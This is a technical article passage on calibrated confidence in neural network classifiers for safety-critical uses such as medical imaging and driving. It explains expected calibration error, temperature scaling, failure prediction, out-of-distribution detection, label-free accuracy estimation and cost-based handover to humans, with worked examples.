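# Calibrated confidence in safety-critical prediction: detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting error rates

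## Confidence, calibration and the tasks that rely on them

In machine learning, calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the share of them that are correct. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, gives the example of a model that labels 100 images with a confidence of 0.9 each and gets 90 right. That model is well calibrated at that confidence level. It would be overconfident if only 75 labels were right, and underconfident if 98 were.

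A model's confidence matters most when someone acts on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic system that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Engineers would also like to use confidence to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, or to help estimate how often a model errs in a new hospital where nobody has yet labelled the scans. Researchers disagree about whether these uses need calibrated confidence, and much of the disagreement comes from treating different tasks as the same.

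### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its answer. In a classifier, it is usually the largest softmax probability. For example, suppose a classifier for apes, bears and dogs produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives softmax probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier answers "ape" with a confidence of 0.84.

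The fact that a classifier's outputs add up to 1 does not make them probabilities of being right, but the way most classifiers are trained gives a better reason to read them that way. Most learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. This loss is 0.17 when that probability is 0.84 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a model that reached the minimum with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Real models have limited data and can overfit them, so they have no such guarantee.

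Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the softmax output a great deal, because softmax uses the exponential function. In the example above, raising the logit for "ape" from 4 to 5 lifts the confidence from 0.84 to 0.94.

### What calibration means and how to measure it

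The formal definition that Guo and colleagues use is short:

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The probability on the left is taken over a distribution of inputs and their true labels, so calibration is a property of a model and a data distribution together. The same classifier can be calibrated on one hospital's scans and badly miscalibrated on another's. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data.

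Strictly speaking, this is top-label calibration, since it concerns only the class the model picks. Minderer and colleagues also define a stronger version that covers every class. For example, of all the inputs to which a model gives "bear" a probability of 0.3, 30% should be bears, even though the model usually picked another class. They use the weaker condition because it is more practical. It is also enough for most of what follows.

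Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two inputs share exactly the same value. The usual solution is to group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for these groups. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

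The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented test set of 1,000 predictions in three groups.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
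|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.065. Over the whole set, the average confidence is 0.825 and the accuracy is 0.78, a gap of 0.045. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the bottom group offsets some of its overconfidence in the other two. ECE uses the absolute value of each group's gap, so the gaps don't cancel.

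ECE therefore depends on how one draws the groups. Merging all three groups into one lowers it to 0.045 without any change in the model. Guo and colleagues used 15 intervals of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 groups of equal size and cautioned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. It is safer to compare ECE values within one study than between two. Because an average can hide a large gap in one group, Guo and colleagues also give the largest single gap (0.10 in the table) for high-risk uses, though they found that figure very sensitive to the choice of groups.

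### Temperature scaling, and what happened in 2017

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the ape photograph become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The answer is still "ape", but the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence, to 0.98 at T = 0.5. Temperature scaling changes neither the answers nor the accuracy, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest.

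To find T, an engineer runs the trained model on held-out labelled examples and picks the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy. The fit takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes the method as arguably the most common approach to calibration, and notes that the best T is usually above 1 because deep classifiers are commonly overconfident.

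That reputation for overconfidence comes largely from 2017 work by Guo and colleagues. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet, then a state-of-the-art type, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet misclassified far fewer images than LeNet (27.8% against 44.9%) but had a higher ECE (16.5% against 4.9%). On most of the other image and text collections they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

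Miscalibration grew with a network's depth and width. It was also worse with batch normalisation (a technique that steadies the signals inside a network during training) and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues suggested a mechanism but did not claim to have shown causes. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training still pushes it to become more confident in those answers, because doing so lowers its cross-entropy. During part of training on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the network's probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy.

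This miscalibration was surprisingly easy to fix. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, which applied a full matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the 5,000 validation images and left ECE at 25.49%, worse than with no correction. Guo and colleagues state that the examples used to fit and test the correction must come from the same distribution as the training data.

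Later studies found that only some generations of models are overconfident. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that several of the most accurate recent designs, including Vision Transformers, were well calibrated without any correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that newer models were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes of photographs, but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. It therefore still works on familiar data, whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but it helps less as the data change.

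### Three tasks that use confidence

Failure prediction means deciding whether a model's answer to each input is wrong. The method takes an input and the model's output and returns a score that should be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. In use, a human reviews every case that scores below a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence.

Researchers mostly judge such scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.50. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the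 AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five confidences would not change it.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a handwritten-digit classifier that got 1.69% of its test images wrong, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97%. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged answers really are errors, and got 48%. Chance would have given 1.7%, so the detector was useful, but the 48% is less encouraging than the AUROC for a person who has to review its flags.

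Another way to score confidence is to measure the model's error rate on the cases it keeps when a human takes the least confident ones. In the table above, the model is wrong on 22% of the 1,000 cases. If a human takes the 200 least confident cases, the model keeps 80% of the work (its coverage) and errs on 17.5% of what it keeps (its risk). If it keeps only the 500 most confident cases, the risk is 10%. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends averaging the risk over all thresholds, and argues with good reason against relying on AUROC alone. Some methods change the classifier itself, and a method that made the classifier worse by adding easily spotted errors would get a higher AUROC. Measuring risk on the cases the model keeps penalizes the method for those extra errors.

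Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input comes from outside the distribution on which the model trained. The method again takes one input and returns one score, but researchers check that score against the input's origin rather than whether the classifier's answer was right. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose baseline uses the largest softmax probability for this task too. AUROC is again a common measure. Another, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, meaning the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

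Jaeger and colleagues object that much work on OOD detection is presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures but tests for something different. They give the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it is shown an ape of a breed missing from the training data, it may well still label the image "ape". An OOD detector should flag this image, but a failure predictor should not, because the label is correct. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary bear, similar to those in the training data, for an ape, the failure predictor should flag the image and the OOD detector should not. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be useful in itself, for instance when a car should slow down in any scene its designers did not foresee, but success at it is weak evidence of success at finding errors.

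Generalisation-error prediction concerns a whole dataset. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a method that takes a trained model, labelled source data (from the distribution on which the model was trained and checked) and unlabelled target data (from the distribution the model faces in use), and returns a single estimate of the model's accuracy on the target data. Researchers then use held-back labels to find the true accuracy, and compute the mean absolute error of the estimates over many target sets. If the true accuracies on three sets are 80%, 60% and 40%, and the estimates are 82%, 67% and 52%, the errors are 2, 7 and 12 points, with a mean of 7.

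The most obvious way to estimate a model's accuracy is to average its confidence. In the worked example, this gives 82.5% for a model whose accuracy is 78%. Another method, ensemble disagreement, estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models give different answers.

The phrase "predicting generalisation" can mislead here because it has an older meaning. Theorists have long tried to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on fresh data from the same distribution, using measures of the model's complexity. Garg and colleagues note that these bounds are usually numerically loose. Methods that estimate error from unlabelled data use the model's behaviour on the inputs in question. They do not rely on this theory and provide no bound.

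Success on single inputs does not guarantee success on datasets, or the reverse. A model could have a confidence of 0.6 on every correct answer and 0.5 on every wrong one. Its AUROC for failure prediction would be 1, but its average confidence would lie between 0.5 and 0.6 whether its accuracy was 20% or 95%. An estimator that returned exactly 78% for the worked example would estimate accuracy perfectly but would not identify any of the 220 wrong answers.

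### Three ways in which data can change

These tasks would be easier if models only ran on data like their training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions, and its effect on a model's confidence depends on what has changed.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which is usually called covariate shift. Fog, for example, changes the pixels in an image of a cyclist but not the correct label. Houben and colleagues mention changes in weather and in camera set-up as typical problems for automated driving. In the strict sense that Garg and colleagues use, the probability of each label given the input stays fixed and the target inputs stay within the range that the source data cover, so only their frequencies differ. Jaeger and colleagues use the term more loosely for any shift that preserves the labels, including blurred images and unfamiliar breeds of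 ape. Under this looser definition, a model may face inputs unlike any it was trained on.

In other cases, known as label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it. If 10% of all patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with the shadow has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The right confidence for the same image therefore depends on how common the disease is among the patients, which the image doesn't show.

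When an input belongs to a new class, such as a meerkat given to the ape-and-bear classifier, neither label is correct. The softmax still divides a total of 1 between "ape" and "bear", so the classifier's confidence cannot fall below 0.5, even though its chance of being right is zero. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish the meerkat, which is still an animal, from a photograph of a house number, which is unrelated to the task. Benchmarks for OOD detection have focused on both kinds of new class, whereas most research on estimating accuracy deals with shifts under which the old labels still apply.

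In practice, several changes in the data tend to occur together. A new hospital may bring another scanner, a different mix of patients and a disease that was absent from the training data. There are three main positions on what calibration can contribute in such conditions. The most common is that safe prediction needs calibrated confidence, because a confidence score used to trigger a handover, raise an alarm or estimate the error rate must match how often the model is right. Critics reply that catching errors and unfamiliar inputs depends on ranking doubtful cases below sound ones, and that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The most sceptical position is that calibration checked on known data gives no assurance about unknown data, where people most want to rely on it.

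## The case that safe prediction needs calibrated confidence

Supporters of calibration argue that people need it to decide how to act on a model's answer. A radiologist who sees "no tumour, 0.97" must decide whether to order another scan, and the number helps only if about 97% of answers with that score are right. Supporters also expect a well-calibrated model to lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so that one number could serve all three tasks described above.

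### When to act and when to hand over

Suppose that a wrong answer costs L, a correct one costs nothing, and handing the case to a human costs c. If an answer is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. This is less than c when

p > 1 − c/L

Take L = 1,000 and c = 10, which might be the costs of a missed tumour and of a second reading. The confidence threshold for acting is then 0.99. If the model is calibrated, one in a hundred of the answers it gives with that confidence is wrong, so acting on them costs 10 on average, the same as a handover. If the model is overconfident and only 95% of those answers are right, acting on them costs 50 on average. A calibration gap of four percentage points therefore makes both the error rate and the average cost of acting five times as high.

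Chow published this rule in 1970. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) stresses that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which nobody does in practice.

A big advantage of the rule is that its threshold can change with the costs. If a handover costs 100 at night because only one radiologist is on duty, the threshold drops to 0.90, and nobody has to retrain the model or label new scans. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes the general form of the rule, in which the cost of a handover can vary by input, but warns that the probabilities are hard to estimate with deep networks. If the model's score only ranked cases, the hospital would have to use labelled examples to find a new threshold each time the costs changed.

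Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, extend the argument to any choice between actions whose payoff depends on a yes-or-no outcome. In their weather example, the penalty is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for going without one in the rain, so someone who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella whenever it was at least 10%. They prove that a person who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold. It rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated forecast is 30%, so the best action for those days is the one that suits a true 30% chance. The same holds for every other forecast value.

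The claim that safe prediction *needs* calibration rests on the converse, which they also prove. If trusting the forecast is the best policy in every decision problem, then the forecast must be calibrated. Suppose it rains on half the days with a forecast of 30%. Someone who is better off carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 40% would trust the forecast and leave it at home on those days, although taking it would be the better policy.

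*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefits of calibration to a decision maker as "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average cost matches what the confidences implied, and no regrets means that no other way of turning the same confidences into actions would have cost less. The overconfident tumour model provides neither, because the hospital expects to pay 10 per case but pays 50, and it would have saved money by handing those cases over.

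Real models are only roughly calibrated, so it matters how much users can lose by trusting their confidences. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed a measure called the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could lose on average this way, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that it is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. If all the tumour model's answers had a confidence of 0.99, its ECE would be 0.04. With losses of up to 1,000 in a single case, the hospital could then lose at most 2 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 80 per case on average by trusting the model's confidences, and it actually loses 40. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the bound as loose, but the bound covers every user, including those whose losses the developer never learns.

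A hospital that assigns a fixed penalty to each kind of error needs only enough calibration to put each case on the correct side of one threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The guarantee also covers only different ways of using the same number. Gopalan and Hu acknowledge that constantly predicting the long-run average is perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

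The cost rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that meets an unfamiliar road sign requiring it to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also means "stop", there is no hazard, but a different mistake could send the car through the junction. When the harm depends on which mistake the network makes, the car needs calibrated probabilities for all the classes, not just for the top answer. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, the number of examples needed for this calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

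### Estimating an error rate without labels

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, consider someone who wants to use an X-ray classifier at a new hospital and needs to know how accurate it will be there. If the classifier is calibrated on the new hospital's scans, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy. To see why, let C be the confidence in an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration then means that E[Z | C], the average of Z among inputs with confidence C, equals C. Averaging over all inputs gives

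accuracy = E[Z] = E[ E[Z | C] ] = E[C] = average confidence

If the classifier is not calibrated, the estimate can be off by at most the ECE:

|accuracy − average confidence| = | E[ E[Z | C] − C ] | ≤ E[ |E[Z | C] − C| ] = ECE

The inequality holds because gaps of opposite sign can cancel on the left side but not in the ECE. The same reasoning applies to the grouped ECE that researchers compute in practice.

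Suppose the classifier gives 600 of the new hospital's scans a confidence of 0.95 and another 400 a confidence of 0.70. The average confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85, so the estimated accuracy is 85%. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Case | Right among the 600 at 0.95 | Right among the 400 at 0.70 | Accuracy | Error of the estimate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 70% | 85% | 0 points | 0 points |
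| Overconfident in both groups | 80% | 50% | 68% | 17 points | 17 points |
| Overconfident in one, underconfident in the other | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 12 points |

In the second case the confidence is 15 points too high in the larger group and 20 points too high in the smaller one. Both gaps are in the same direction, so the estimate is off by the full ECE, 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points. In the third case the model is 10 points overconfident in the larger group and 15 points underconfident in the smaller one. Weighted by size, each gap contributes 6 points and the two cancel, so the hospital's estimate of the error rate would be exactly right even though the model is badly calibrated.

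The hospital could still make wrong decisions about which scans to hand over with that model. If a wrong answer carried a loss of 100 and a handover a loss of 10, the threshold would be 0.90, and the hospital would act on the 600 scans with a confidence of 0.95. Since only 85% of those answers are right, acting would carry an average loss of 15 per scan, so the hospital should have handed them over for a loss of 10 each. So calibration is sufficient for estimating an error rate well, but not necessary.

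The identity concerns expected values, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would rarely score exactly 85% on these 1,000 scans. If its errors were independent, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is small compared with the 17-point difference in the second case.

The argument depends on the classifier being calibrated on the target data. Temperature scaling on the old hospital's scans can bring the ECE close to zero there, but the bound uses the ECE at the new hospital. Measuring that requires labels from the new hospital, and anyone with enough of those could count the errors directly. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to think that calibration will carry over. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence usually overestimated accuracy on shifted data, and they preferred to estimate accuracy from the change in average confidence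 between the source and target data.

### One number for unfamiliar inputs too

The same identity suggests why calibration might help with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If it is calibrated on each set separately, its average confidence must be 0.95 on the first and 0.30 on the second. A threshold on confidence would then catch many unfamiliar inputs, and the system might not need a separate detector for them.

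Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a more formal argument. A model can't learn from its training data which labels are correct in regions the data don't cover. They therefore look for the prediction that does best in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the true label after seeing it. One of their measures is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

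Take the classifier from the previous section that gave a photograph probabilities of 0.84 for "ape", 0.11 for "bear" and 0.04 for "dog". If the adversary makes "dog" the correct label, the Brier score is 1.64. A prediction of one third for each class scores 0.67 whichever label is correct, and no other prediction has a better worst case. When it is uncertain whether an input is familiar, the best prediction is a mixture:

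prediction = P(familiar) × model's prediction + P(unfamiliar) × uniform prediction

If the photograph has a 50% chance of being familiar, the probability of "ape" becomes 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.59. If it is certainly unfamiliar, the probability falls to 0.33. A system using the cost rule would then hand the photograph to a human without any special check for unfamiliar inputs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good model must be distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty rises with the distance between an input and the training examples. Ordinary networks can fail at this because they may map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. Their method limits how much each hidden layer can distort distances and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a type of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data.

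The formula assumes that the probability of an input being familiar is known, but OOD detection has to estimate that probability. The formula shows how confidence should behave once a system has a good detector, but gives no reason to think that calibrating an ordinary classifier would produce one. The worst case is also very pessimistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a classifier that has learned the class "truck" and is given a pickup truck, for which "truck" is a sensible answer. With ten classes, the uniform prediction gives this answer a confidence of 0.1. Such low confidence would help to flag the input as unfamiliar, but if most such answers are right, good calibration requires a much higher number.

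In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to build models whose predicted probabilities would serve all these purposes, without a special score for each task. They said that research on detecting new classes had produced methods that often made other tasks worse. They tested image and text models with up to a billion parameters on ten types of task across 40 datasets, including calibration, handing over doubtful cases and detecting new classes. They reported new best results on many of the datasets.

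This is good evidence that one model can do several of these jobs well. It is weaker evidence for calibration, because the models' size and their training on up to four billion examples could have improved both the calibration and the detection of new classes. Even Tran and colleagues used the distance between internal representations, rather than confidence, to detect new classes without first adapting the model to the known ones.

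### What safety engineers ask of confidence

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers, with an emphasis on transport. They call it "crucial" that uncertainty estimates in safety-critical systems are calibrated. They also want confidence to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, and systems to detect unfamiliar inputs so that a human or a conventional program can take over. They treat these as separate requirements and do not claim that calibration ensures the other two.

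Engineers want a probability partly because they can combine it with other risks. Abrecht and colleagues note that safety engineers typically define risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Suppose that a car passes 500 stop signs a month and its camera network misses 1% of them, or five a month. If a second camera misses only 2% of those five, the car misses a sign about once in ten months, and an engineer can weigh this rate against the harm that a missed sign would do. An engineer couldn't do this calculation with a score of 7.3 on an arbitrary scale. The two-camera estimate assumes that the second camera misses only 2% of the signs that the first one missed, but in fog it may miss many more.

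*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) notes that engineers often cannot derive the value of a safety indicator at which a system counts as safe enough. Calibrated confidence helps with this problem because, when the costs are known, the cost rule gives the threshold for handing over a case. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) also describes confidence as useful for monitoring a vehicle's perception while it is driving.

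An auditor can check a probability against outcomes. Among 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.99, a calibrated model should make about 10 errors. If it makes 50, the auditor has strong evidence that 0.99 is too high. An auditor can't check an arbitrary score this way because it doesn't imply an error rate, but can still test how well it ranks cases.

Checking calibration over the whole range of confidence is harder. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues point out that no finite sample is enough to estimate the exact ECE in general. Gopalan and Hu show that the exact ECE is also unstable. Suppose a model is always wrong on one input and always right on another, and the two inputs are equally common. If its confidence is 0.5 on both, its ECE is 0. If its confidence moves to 0.499 on the first and 0.501 on the second, its ECE jumps to 0.499.

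Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much a user could gain from correcting the confidences without reversing the order of any two. They prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate this gain. The restriction matters little when the confidence only decides which cases go to a human, since raising or lowering the threshold amounts to such a correction.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin's 2022 master's thesis at ETH Zürich, turns these ideas into a test. Its main example is a system that estimates an aircraft's position over a runway so that a controller can decide in time whether to land or abort. Valentin argues that only overconfidence is dangerous here. Situations that a model calls safe with probability p should turn out to be safe *at least* that often. Under the cost rule, an underconfident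 model would cause unnecessary handovers, which are undesirable but do not cause a crash.

Valentin also requires the test to pass within subgroups, because a model could be underconfident by day and overconfident at dusk but look calibrated overall. Houben and colleagues mention a similar refinement for object detectors, a version of ECE that accounts for an object's size and its position in the image. Valentin recommends about 10,000 samples per subgroup and a tolerance of 10%, which keeps the chance of failing a perfectly calibrated model below 1%. That tolerance would be far too wide for the tumour example. A model that was right 89% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 could pass, and acting on its answers would cost about 110 per case instead of 10.

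Even with this test, Valentin does not consider confidence sufficient. The model produces its confidence as well as its answer, so both can be wrong on a new kind of input. He therefore requires a separate check for unfamiliar inputs to decide whether the system can rely on the model's stated uncertainty.

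## The case that ranking matters more than calibration

Critics of the calibration argument hold that a confidence score is mainly useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A hospital whose radiologists have time to check 100 of a model's answers a day wants those 100 to include as many errors as possible. How many errors they include depends on the order of the scores rather than their values, and calibration doesn't guarantee a good order.

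### Two extreme models

Suppose two binary classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Since 90% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0. However, its right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so its AUROC for failure prediction is 0.5. A radiologist who checks 100 cases can only pick them at random, and will find about 10 of the 100 errors.

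The second classifier gives every right answer a confidence of 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.505 sends only the 100 errors to the radiologist. But its calibration is terrible, with an ECE of 0.49 if each confidence value forms its own group.

Jaeger and colleagues use similar sketches to argue that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and they question the use of calibrated scores that don't rank cases. A score can meet both requirements perfectly only if it is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. They note that softmax confidence cannot do this. With ten classes, the largest probability is at least 0.1, so if the model is calibrated, at least a tenth of its answers at any confidence level are right. Every wrong answer therefore has the same confidence as some right ones, so a perfectly calibrated softmax classifier that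 makes any errors cannot rank its answers perfectly.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score shows how calibration and ranking combine. The version used here scores only the confidence in the chosen answer. With C for the confidence and Z for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), as before, the score is the average of (C − Z)². Let A be the accuracy among answers with confidence C, and let a be the overall accuracy. Within a group of answers that share the same confidence, C − A is constant and A − Z averages zero, so the cross term vanishes:

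E[(C − Z)²] = E[(C − A)²] + E[(A − Z)²]

In a group with accuracy A, the average of (A − Z)² is A(1 − A). Averaging this over all groups gives a(1 − a) − E[(A − a)²], and therefore

Brier score = E[(C − A)²] − E[(A − a)²] + a(1 − a)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. The table gives the terms for the two extreme classifiers and for the 1,000 predictions in the first section's ECE example, with each of the example's three groups treated as a single confidence value.

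| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 when right, 0.50 when wrong | 0.241 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.241 | 1 |
| The ECE example | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.69 |

The first classifier's confidence is useless for finding errors, yet its Brier score is much better than the second's. Jaeger and colleagues argue that such scores make an evaluation less clear when the intended use needs only ranking or only calibration.

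Failure prediction needs resolution, but it also needs confidence to be higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones, which resolution doesn't measure. A classifier with a confidence of 0.50 when right and 0.51 when wrong would still have a resolution of 0.090, but its AUROC would be 0. Estimating accuracy from average confidence needs only a low reliability term, and the first classifier does it perfectly. The cost rule for handing over cases needs both resolution and a low reliability term, because confidence has to be accurate and has to differ between safe and risky cases. Neither term is calculated from where an input came from, so neither directly measures OOD detection.

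The best argument for putting ranking first is that, on familiar data, a score that ranks well is easy to calibrate, but calibration doesn't fix bad ranking. An engineer with labelled examples can remove most of the reliability term by replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. In the ECE example, 0.95 becomes 0.90, 0.80 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 becomes 0.60, while the resolution stays at 0.016. The same replacement changes the second extreme classifier's 0.51 to 1 and its 0.50 to 0, which makes it perfect. It doesn't improve the first classifier, which has only one confidence value.

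Recent evaluations often measure ranking and calibration separately. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026), which compares classifiers that predict where a program has bugs, found that predictive performance and calibration were correlated but distinct, and it advises checking calibration before deployment. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures calibration with ECE and separately tests whether confidence is higher for correct decisions than for errors. It also counts errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9, because a reviewer who checks only low-confidence cases would miss them.

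### When temperature scaling can change the order

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot reorder cases. If d is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

This rises with d at every temperature, so the case with the larger gap always has the higher confidence. With more classes, the confidence depends on the gaps d₁, d₂ and so on between the top logit and each of the others:

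confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d₁/T) + exp(−d₂/T) + …)

Suppose the classifier for apes, bears and dogs produces the logits 4, 2 and −2 for one photograph and 4, 1 and 1 for another. At temperature T = 1 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second photograph ranks higher. At T = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.69, and the order reverses. The first photograph has one class with a logit fairly close to the highest, and the second has two classes with logits further below it. Raising the temperature gives classes with lower logits more influence on the confidence.

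Some apparent gains in ranking from temperature scaling may also come from avoiding rounding errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high softmax values to exactly 1, which turns differences between cases into ties. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, this happened in 82% of cases. The model's AUROC for failure prediction was 85.9% with 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% with 64-bit. They recommend using 64-bit arithmetic or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

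### Calibration methods that made errors harder to catch

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether popular calibration methods help catch errors. They trained four types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, running each experiment three times, and a ResNet-18 on the larger ImageNet. In these comparisons, the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

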